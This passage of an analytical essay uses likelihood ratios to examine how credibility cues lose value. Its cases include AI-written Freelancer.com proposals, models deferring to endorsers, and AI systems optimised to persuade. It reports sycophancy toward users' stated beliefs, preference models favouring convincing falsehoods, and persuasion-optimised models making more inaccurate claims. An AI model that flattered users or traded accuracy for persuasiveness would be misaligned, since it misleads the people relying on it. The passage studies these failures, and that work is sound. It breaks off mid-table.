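When these restraints weaken, more people imitate the cue. The confident tone in the first section accompanies 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Now suppose that a share f of all speakers starts to sound confident whatever they know, while the others carry on as before. The ratio becomes

(f + (1 − f) × 0.8) ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 0.4)

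At f = 0.5 this is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and at f = 0.9 it is 0.98/0.94, or 1.04. If only speakers of false claims imitate the tone, and f is the share of them who do, the top of the fraction stays at 0.8:

0.8 ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 0.4)

| Share who imitate (f) | Ratio if imitators are as common among true claims as false | Belief, starting from 50% | Ratio if only speakers of false claims imitate | Belief, starting from 50% |
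|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 67% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 61% | 1.45 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 56% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 2/3 | 1.17 | 54% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% | 0.85 | 46% |

Indiscriminate imitation can push the ratio towards 1 but not past it. When only people who are wrong imitate, the ratio reaches 1 once two thirds of them do so. If more do, it falls below 1, and a confident tone becomes evidence against the claim. In the last case, a judge who hasn't noticed the change and still uses a ratio of 2 will be 67% sure of each confident claim, although only 46% of those claims are true.

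Imitators never hedge. If they are equally common behind true and false claims, a hedged tone, by contrast, keeps its ratio of one third however many imitators there are. It does become rare, and at f = 0.9 speakers hedge only 4% of claims. If only speakers of false claims imitate, hedging becomes a sign of truth at f = 0.9, where 20% of true claims and 6% of false ones are hedged, a ratio of 3.3.

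### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The spread of language models let economists watch this happen to a real signal. On Freelancer.com, employers post small, short-term remote jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, the site gave workers with certain paid memberships a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who has used it.

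Galdin and Silbert studied 61,000 coding jobs from 2021 to mid-2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five assessed how well the proposal fit the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details, and these counted double. The other four assessed general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. If a worker had copied a proposal from one of their own earlier ones, it got no credit for fit. Galdin and Silbert also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

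Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers valued a proposal's fit with the job, but its general polish had no detectable effect on their choices. The cost account would predict this, because a worker can reuse one polished proposal in many applications.

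Employers had good reason to care about fit. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-fitting proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same worker. Among hired workers, those with higher fit scores more often finished the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent on the application reduced this link by 41%, so much of the score's predictive value reflected effort.

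Afterwards, proposals scored higher but were less useful to employers. The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and to 11.9 for proposals written with the site's own tool. Among the tool's proposals, those that workers had spent longer on scored lower. A one-standard-deviation increase in score was now worth $15 instead of $26, and the score no longer predicted a five-star result. The later sample of hired workers is smaller (1,659 compared with 8,185), but its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent still predicted success about as well as before, but employers could no longer judge that effort from the proposals.

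This is a comparison over time, and other things changed in those years, including the jobs that employers posted, but the timing points to language models. Until ChatGPT appeared, a score three points higher went with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being chosen. The advantage then began to shrink, and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its tool. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a good proposal from a bad one, but the difference was now weaker evidence about the worker.

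To estimate the signal's value, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. In the model, the score's correlation with ability is 0.55. By the conversion in the last section, an above-average proposal would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favor of the worker being in the abler half, though this figure is rough because the scores are skewed. They then simulated the same market without written signals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off because the weaker workers they hired charged less.

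These figures depend on the model, because Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability from prices and effort rather than measuring it directly. That inference assumes Spence's account is right, so the 0.55 isn't independent evidence for it. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas employers in the later data still gave proposals some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's introduction using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, submitted on the same site from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the application and the job post. Workers who had previously written generic applications gained most from the tool, which narrowed the gap between them and the others. After its introduction, the link between tailoring and getting a private message from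 the employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared.

The link to private messages fell by 70% for applications written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the applications written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, but one would also expect their link to weaken if employers can't tell the two groups apart. A judge who can't separate them has to apply the mixture's likelihood ratio to everyone, so workers who still write their own proposals lose credit because others don't. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while newcomers cut it by just over a quarter.

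Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews, and whether employers messaged them grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or wages.

That doesn't contradict the simulation, because the share of jobs filled doesn't show whether the abler applicants got them. Workers also wrote only 17% of applications with the tool in these first months. The two studies do disagree about how well reputation can replace a tailored proposal. Cui and colleagues suggest that it partly did. Galdin and Silbert find that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal, although reputation does predict five-star results in their data. Reputation also doesn't help workers who have none, and applicants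 who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT, up from 13%. Both studies use the same website in overlapping periods, so they aren't fully independent evidence that the signal weakened.

### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found something like the reversal in the table. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and estimated from the wording of the abstracts which ones a language model had helped to write. For preprints posted since 2023, they measured the complexity of the writing from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

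More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among unassisted papers but a lower chance among assisted papers, which were more complex on average. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference, and it held for other features of style, including promotional language.

Kusumegi and colleagues write that language models have reversed the relationship between complexity and quality, but their data support a narrower claim. They compare assisted with unassisted papers from the same period, not papers from before and after language models, and they say they can't establish causes. Researchers with weaker results may use the models more. The detection method also tends to miss heavily edited text, so the papers it flags are probably those whose authors put in the least effort. Among those papers, complexity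 may partly measure how much of the abstract a model wrote. Readers who can't tell which papers are assisted see both groups mixed together, and in that mix there could be almost no relationship between complexity and quality.

The number of papers is growing too. After their first detectable use of a language model, researchers posted between 36% and 60% more papers than comparable colleagues, depending on the repository. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors with more to read and fewer cues to quality may rely on an author's pedigree and institution, much as employers on Freelancer.com came to rely on work histories. This would undo some of the benefit that researchers who struggle with English get from the models. Output rose by 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking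 countries.

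## Whether language models weigh these cues in proportion to reliability

Employers on Freelancer.com gave tailored proposals less weight once the proposals became less informative. Language models also respond to such cues, but they learn to do so in training, mostly from text that people wrote. Whether a model gives a cue the right weight therefore depends on what it learned from that text and whether it uses what it learned when making a decision.

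### What human text teaches a model about sources

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which is easier if the model can tell what kind of author is writing. A boiling point is probably the accepted figure if the page reads like a chemistry handbook, but it could be any number if the page reads like a forum joke. A model that uses tone, layout and names to tell the two apart predicts better, so training rewards it for learning which kinds of author make which kinds of statement.

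Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models also group truthful authors together. People who write encyclopaedias and scientific papers share stylistic features, and a model could represent them as a single "persona" that tends to tell the truth. Two findings fitted this idea. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activations could predict whether its answer would be truthful before the model had written it. Further training on true answers about some topics also made a model more truthful about others, as one would expect if the training had strengthened the persona and not only its knowledge of individual facts.

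Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that models can learn to treat an arbitrary mark as a sign of reliability. They trained models on statements about which made-up name stood for which famous person. One random string marked the statements that agreed with other training data, and a different string marked those that didn't. They then trained the models on new statements with the same strings. The models' later answers relied more on the new statements that carried the reliable string, although nothing else set those statements apart. Models could learn to trust a letterhead in the same way.

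Predicting text mostly teaches a model what a source would say, because a text seldom records whether its claims proved right. Texts do show which sources people quote and admire. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, hold that models absorb people's credibility preferences from training data. If so, models could absorb people's mistakes too. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, suggest that this training rewards models for deferring to whatever the prompt contains. Neither paper tests its explanation.

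There is some evidence that models link an expert's style with an expert's title. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in the styles of people with different levels of expertise, without mentioning any titles. They subtracted a model's average activations on the least expert answers from its average on the most expert ones to get a direction representing expert style. When they removed this direction while the model answered other questions, the model became less likely to follow a sentence saying that a physician favoured a wrong answer. Adding the direction made endorsements from people of low standing more persuasive. Since the direction came from style alone, its effect on titles suggests that the model uses a shared representation for the two cues.

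### Titles

In their main experiment, Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, each with at most 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. A question came either alone or with a one-line endorsement, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. Each field had four levels of endorser. Each endorser backed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another, without giving a reason.

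Endorsements generally influenced the models' answers more when the endorser had more expertise. The table shows the results for one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of them correctly.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
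| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| Chief resident | 65.9% | 45.0% | 55.5% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% | 55.6% |

Mammen and colleagues treat the fall to 18.7% as a sign of authority bias, but an endorser who is right half the time on a four-option question is far more accurate than chance. They name the true answer 50% of the time and any particular wrong answer about 17% of the time, so their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Even in the experiment, the physician's endorsements slightly raised the model's average accuracy. Outside it, they would help whenever physicians were right on more than 48% of such questions, as qualified physicians should be.

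The model's response to students is harder to defend. It did worse when the first-year student backed the right answer than when the student backed a wrong one, as if a student's support counted against an answer. That would be reasonable only if first-year students did worse than people who guess. Both Gemma models in the study showed the same pattern on these questions. (Mammen and colleagues describe the effect of the student's correct endorsements on DeepSeek-R1 as near zero, but their full results give a fall of 12.7 points.)

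Models also became more confident when high-ranking experts endorsed wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. DeepSeek-R1's entropy fell by 0.26 when the physician endorsed a wrong answer and by 0.62 when the physician endorsed the right one. Some increase in confidence is reasonable for anyone who trusts physicians' judgment. The smaller fall for wrong answers suggests that the model's own knowledge still had some influence.

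One exception to this pattern was that Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate on the algebra problems even when the endorser was wrong, so the extra sentence must have affected its answers in some way other than by conveying an opinion. Unaided, the models answered only 18% to 36% of these problems correctly, so they should defer to almost any competent endorser. Mammen and colleagues report that "reasoning" models were about as susceptible as the others. But they took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, without letting it write out its reasoning, so the result doesn't show how these models would respond after reasoning.

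Bajaj and Tiganj gave four models yes-or-no questions with endorsements that carried no information, because the endorsers were right on a random half of the questions (a likelihood ratio of 1). The models read that one, three, five or nine people or systems had all given the same answer. On reading questions that included the passage, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts had endorsed it, 16% when nine other language models had, and 10% to 12% when there was no endorsement. Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models.

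The models couldn't know that the experts were no more accurate than chance, and taking the sentence about them at face value would have justified more deference than the models showed. A judge who gets 89% of questions right should give odds of about 8 to 1 on her own answer. If nine independent experts, each right only 60% of the time, all choose the other answer, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38, which outweighs those odds. She could still suspect that the experts were not independent or had never been asked.

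Bajaj and Tiganj could see the probabilities behind the answers of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When nine experts disagreed with the correct answer, the odds of the wrong one rose by a factor of about 2,900, compared with about 40 for nine language models and about 10 for nine friends. Those shifts would be right if the nine sources were independent and each expert were right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. These accuracies don't seem too high. But when one expert and one language model disagreed and the expert was wrong, the odds shifted towards the expert's answer by a factor of about 20. A single expert would have to be right at least 95% of the time to justify that shift. The model thus gave the first expert a lot of weight and each additional one much less. Giving later experts much less weight makes sense if experts tend to make the same mistakes, but the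 experiment doesn't show whether 95% is a fair estimate of the first expert's accuracy.

An expert's title should matter less when the expert has no special reason to know the answer. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and organisations, and attributed some of these facts to people with academic titles. The titles had only a weak effect on which fact the models chose. Having a doctorate doesn't help someone know where an unfamiliar company has its headquarters, so a weak effect is about right.

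### Sources with a measured record

The experiments on titles use invented endorsers, so they can't compare a model's trust in a source with that source's actual record. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses 132 real news sites that other researchers had scored for reliability by combining several rating systems. In its benchmark, Learn2Discern, a model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. It is then told that one of the sites reports a figure, which is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and answers again. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that a model should move its answer further toward the site's figure when the site is more reliable.

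In one study, 13 models completed nearly 670,000 trials. The amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the reliability of the site making the claim and 0.07 with the site's popularity, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Both figures might be low partly because the answers to different questions are on different scales. A second measure avoids that problem by comparing two sites that make the same claim about the same question. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of these comparisons, and chance would give 50%.

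Popularity is a poor guide in this test, because Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the sites so that famous and obscure ones were equally likely to be reliable. They suspect that models learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness. Schuster and colleagues found a similar preference with invented sources, where models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

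Among the 13 models, the larger and newer ones were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, though models released after GPT-5 were not tested and may do better. The larger and newer models were better at keeping their correct answers when a site gave a wrong figure. GPT-5 kept 92% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%.

It is unclear how much weight reliability deserved in this test. A site that spreads conspiracy theories may still copy a World Bank figure correctly, so a low reliability score might be weak evidence that such a number is wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the kind of claim, but nobody has data on this for enough sources. If reliability matters little for these questions, models that nearly ignore it make a small mistake. That would not explain why they paid more attention to popularity.

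A model could ignore a site's reliability because it doesn't know how reliable the site is or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these possibilities, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models knew something about the sites. With this prompt, the size of the models' updates correlated much more strongly with their own ratings (0.46) than with the published scores (0.09).

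Ashkinaze and colleagues regard 0.46 as far below the ideal of 1 and conclude that the models often failed to apply their own ratings. But even a perfect Bayesian wouldn't reach 1, because how far she moves her answer also depends on how sure she was of it and how far the claim is from it.

### Knowing which source is better without using it

In an experiment described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues swapped two observers' track records. This experiment tests the same gap, because the prompt states those records outright. The observers give conflicting reports, for example about where an object is. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in only four. The two current reports are otherwise alike.

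The table shows how often selected models named the better observer and how many percentage points their choices shifted when the records were swapped. The last column shows the shift when only the order of the text changed.

| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
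| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

The benchmark doesn't set a correct choice, but the records imply one if the object must be in one of two places. An observer who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, and one who is right seven times in eight has a ratio of 7. Eight reports is a short record, so a cautious judge might estimate that the better observer is right only 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of 4. With either ratio, the judge should always side with the better observer, and swapping the records should therefore change the choice every time, an effect of 100 points. By this standard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also gave the records too little weight, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

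GPT-6 Sol's score doesn't show that it gives observers' records the right weight, because the test measures only which side a model takes. The model would have changed sides just as reliably if it had thought one observer was right 51% of the time and the other 50%. The test can therefore show that a model ignores a record, but not that it trusts a record too much.

Prompting can get models to use some of this knowledge. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts after the original scenario for three Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to about 26. Putting the same facts in a structured list had no further effect, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at 65 points, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with every prompt.

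In Learn2Discern, too, asking a model to rate the site first made its updates fit the site's reliability better. Telling the models to combine their prior and the new evidence as a Bayesian would had the same benefit, but it made them update too much and abandon correct answers more often. A prompt can therefore make a model use a cue without making it weigh the cue correctly.

A model's stated judgments about sources may also conflict with how it treats them. Schuster and colleagues prompted models to pick the more credible of two sources, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one source when prompted about credibility and the other when choosing between facts.

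### Repetition, hearsay and hedging

Schuster and colleagues found that models ranked sources consistently, with 11 of the 13 preferring both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The facts were fictional, so no answer was correct, but the ranking seems a sensible starting point. Repetition could reverse it, however. In one test, a table from a government agency contradicted one from a social media user, and the researchers printed the user's table twice under the same name. All the models then favoured the user's version, and the repetition changed their preferences by 30 points on average.

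A second copy of a user's table gives a judge no new information. Agreement between two different users might be better evidence than one user's view, but the models didn't respond to the number of users as such. Their preferences changed by 34 points when each of two users had a separate copy of the table, but by only 6 when both names stood above a single copy. The evidence is the same in both cases, so at least one of these responses must be wrong, however much weight two social media users deserve.

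Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training one small model, Gemma-3 4B, to answer the same way with and without a repeated table. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by more than three quarters and kept most of the model's preference for better sources.

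Some newer models are better at telling copies from independent evidence. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B shifted its choices by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second speaker passed on the same original record, and by 59 when the second speaker had a separate record. This is the right order, since only the separate record is new evidence. But the same model almost ignored the observers' past accuracy, so a model can handle one feature of a source well and another badly.

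*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how models treat information from an anonymous source. Models estimated how likely a statement was, given a description of a scene, and then received one more sentence that human annotators had classed as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet streets suggest rain, but news of a nearby water festival makes rain less likely. Jhang presented the extra sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, including recent models such as gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, learning the fact moved estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations.

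Models should move less on hearsay than on a fact they have learned, but nobody knows how much less, and Jhang makes no claim about this. A locally run copy of Qwen3-8B moved about 19 points for a fact it had learned and only about 2 points less for one that someone had said, so it treated an anonymous speaker as almost certainly right. The hearsay wording also made several models move the wrong way more often. They became less sure of a statement after being told that someone had said something in its favour, or surer after being told that someone had said something against it. That response would make sense if the speaker were wrong more often than right, but nothing in the prompt suggests this.

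Models that grade answers also react to hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty to answers without otherwise changing them. The graders tended to mark down answers with such phrases, especially those that expressed uncertainty. Among the forecasters discussed earlier, tentative wording was at best weakly associated with greater accuracy. If the same is true of the graded answers, penalizing hedging is a mistake. The penalty would also give anyone who writes for such graders a reason to remove hedges.

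### Comparing an update with Bayes' rule

*BASIL* checks a model's response to an opinion without needing to know the true answer. The researchers ask a model for the probability of an outcome, and then for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. They use Bayes' rule to calculate from these three numbers the probability that the model *should* give the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compare it with the probability that the model states. They collect the stated probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person who believes the outcome will occur, and with the user who believes it ("I believe").

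Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It estimates that the buyer would raise her offer 60% of the time if there is going to be a deal and 20% of the time if there isn't. Once she raises it, the model's estimate should be 75% by Bayes' rule. Suppose its actual estimate is 70% without an opinion, 80% when a third party, Anna, expects a deal, and 90% when the user does. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one in *BASIL*. Anna's opinion raises the odds from 2.3 to 4, a factor of about 1.7. The same opinion from the user raises them to 9, a further factor of 2.25. *BASIL* counts the first factor as ordinary social evidence and the further factor as sycophancy.

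*BASIL* reports this comparison for six models, and in all six the user's opinion carried more weight than the third party's. The extra ratio was about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.08 for GPT-4o mini, 1.9 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 3.2 for its 1-billion-parameter version. Some extra weight could be reasonable, since users may sometimes know more than strangers. But the tasks were to predict how a conversation would end and to judge what is moral or culturally acceptable, and the prompts gave no reason to think the user was better informed.

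*BASIL*'s normative score measures how far a model's answer is from the model's own Bayesian answer, and the user's opinion changed this error little on average. In the main results, the models were already inconsistent with Bayes' rule without any opinion, with typical errors ranging from 0.20 to 0.45 across models on a scale from 0 to 1. The opinion changed these errors by between −0.03 and +0.06. It usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when a model hadn't moved far enough, mostly because an upward push brings a low estimate closer to the target and takes a high one further away.

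This second measure uses the same target in all three versions, 75% in the example, which amounts to giving the opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that gives a well-informed user's opinion the weight it deserves would therefore seem to have made an error. The comparison with a third party avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the third party's opinion is worth as much as the user's.

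The researchers also trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama to give answers consistent with its own probabilities. In one version of the training, the extra ratio for the user's opinion fell from 3.2 to about 1.1, but the ratio for a third party's opinion rose from about 1 to 1.9. The model stopped favouring the user mainly because it gave other people's opinions more weight.

### Which fault each result shows

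The results fall under the four faults distinguished in the first section: responding to a cue that carries no information, giving an informative cue the wrong weight, counting a cue twice, and using a cue that is irrelevant to the task.

| Result | Fault |
|---|---|
| Choices depend on the order of the text (Zhang and colleagues) | Responding to a cue that carries no information |
| Models follow a physician or nine experts to a wrong answer (Mammen and colleagues; Bajaj and Tiganj) | None shown, because real experts might deserve this much weight |
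| A first-year student's support counts against an answer (Mammen and colleagues) | Wrong weight, in the wrong direction |
| Updates follow popularity more than reliability (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Wrong weight, though reliability may matter little for these questions |
| Models name the better source but don't side with it (Zhang and colleagues) | Wrong weight, too little |
| A second copy of a table reverses a preference (Schuster and colleagues) | Counting a cue twice |
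| "Someone said" reduces an update (Jhang) | None shown for the reduction, but probably wrong weight where the update changes direction |
| "I believe" has more effect than a third party's belief (*BASIL*) | Wrong weight, unless the user knows more |

The penalty for hedging could be either of two faults. If a grader can't check an answer and has to estimate whether it is correct, hedging is evidence, and the penalty may be too large or in the wrong direction. If the grader can compare the answer with a known solution, hedging is irrelevant to whether the two match, and the penalty is an instance of the fourth fault. The other experiments couldn't have revealed the fourth fault because they asked models what was true or which report to believe, and sources are relevant to both questions.

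## Arguments from AI systems optimised to persuade

Language models write arguments as well as judge them. A model is an *optimised speaker* if someone has selected its arguments, or trained it to write them, for their effect on readers. Judges learn from human writers how strongly a confident tone or a well-informed page indicates correctness. What they learn may not apply to an optimised speaker, because its arguments can show the same cues with a much weaker link to correctness.

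### How an AI speaker differs from a human one

A language model can in seconds write a page that sounds expert, whether or not its claims are right, while a person needs knowledge or time to do so. This change made tailored proposals on Freelancer.com weaker evidence of a freelancer's ability.

A chatbot also faces almost no penalty for a confident mistake in a one-off conversation with a stranger, whereas an engineer who signs a note about a bridge risks her career if somebody catches her in one. Sounding sure is therefore to the chatbot's advantage however likely its claim is to be wrong. The company behind the chatbot has a reputation, but it suffers only if users discover the mistakes and talk about them.

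Many judges hear arguments from the same system. Two councillors who put the same question to the same model have only one independent opinion between them, like Goldman's reflectors, even if neither knows that the other asked. But scale can also help the listener, because anyone can put a thousand questions with known answers to a model and publish the score, which nobody can do with the engineer. A novice can therefore get a track record for a model more easily than for most experts.

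Finally, training can select for whatever persuades the judge. Human persuaders also learn from experience, but they seldom find out how much each conversation changed someone's mind. A developer can measure this across tens of thousands of conversations and train the model on the results.

### Choosing among drafts

Suppose that a system writes n drafts of its argument for a claim and sends a confident one if it has any. As in the first section's example, each draft for a true claim has an 80% chance of sounding confident and each draft for a false claim a 40% chance, independently of the other drafts. A true claim then goes out hedged only if all n drafts are hedged, which has a probability of 0.2ⁿ. For a false claim the probability is 0.6ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a confident tone is therefore

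(1 − 0.2ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

| Drafts (n) | True claims sent in a confident tone | False claims sent in a confident tone | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.01 | 50% |

The system can have this effect without intending to deceive anyone or knowing which claims are true. An editor who likes assured prose and picks their favourite of ten drafts would have the same effect. A judge who still uses a likelihood ratio of 2 will be 67% sure of each confident claim from a ten-draft system, although only half of those claims are true.

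A hedged message becomes stronger evidence that a claim is false as the number of drafts (n) increases, because the message is hedged only if every draft was. Its likelihood ratio falls from 1/3 at n = 1 to 1/9 at n = 2 and 1/243 at n = 5. But at n = 5 only 8% of false claims go out hedged, so the judge rarely benefits.

The calculation assumes that each draft is independent of the others. If a system always words its argument for a given claim in the same tone, the ratio stays at 2 however many drafts it writes. Real systems presumably fall between these extremes.

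It also assumes that the system argues for a fixed claim, as an advocate does. If the system is answering a question, each draft may give a different answer. Suppose each draft has a 50% chance of being right, and right answers sound confident 80% of the time and wrong ones 40%. Then 67% of the confident drafts are right. A system that writes ten drafts nearly always has a confident one to send, so about 67% of its answers are right, compared with 50% for a system that writes one. Selecting for confidence makes this system more accurate, and readers are right to be 67% sure of its confident answers.

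### What human preferences reward

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the preference model scores highly. This rewards accuracy as far as people can recognise it, along with any other quality they like.

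Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined which features of responses predict people's choices in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more "authoritative", meaning worded confidently or forcefully and perhaps without enough nuance. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted which response people had preferred in 71% of new pairs. No single feature changed a response's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though authoritative wording predicted preferences better in some versions of the analysis. Greater truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

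Sharma and colleagues then tested selection on 266 common misconceptions. They had a model write up to 4,096 responses to each, with instructions to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect selector could have found a truthful response about 75% of the time, but the preference model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, chose one only about 25% of the time. As in the question-answering example, selection still made the responses more truthful than they would have been without it. The preference model fell short of the perfect selector because it sometimes scored a convincing falsehood above a correction.

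Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that assertive wording makes human raters less likely to notice errors. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), measured the effects of optimising models to persuade. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, each assigned a stance to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation.

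One of their methods put choosing among drafts into practice. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. A language model with web access checked the factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how this method and three other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

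| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (two Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to invent information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

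The first two changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate, but the last two show that lower accuracy doesn't by itself make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracies may be a by-product. Across their conditions, persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims a model made, and the number of inaccurate claims had no additional positive effect once they controlled for the total.

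Choosing among replies helped commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the selector less to choose from. The draft calculation would also predict a small gain if the drafts were nearly identical.

The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Its listeners therefore heard roughly twice as many accurate claims (about 16 instead of 8) and more than four times as many inaccurate ones (about 10 instead of 2). Whether this left them better informed depends on whether they could tell the accurate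 claims from the inaccurate ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

A follow-up to this work, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that human experts mostly can't match AI at persuasion. It compared several leading models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. British participants messaged a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was human. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They later received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

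| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
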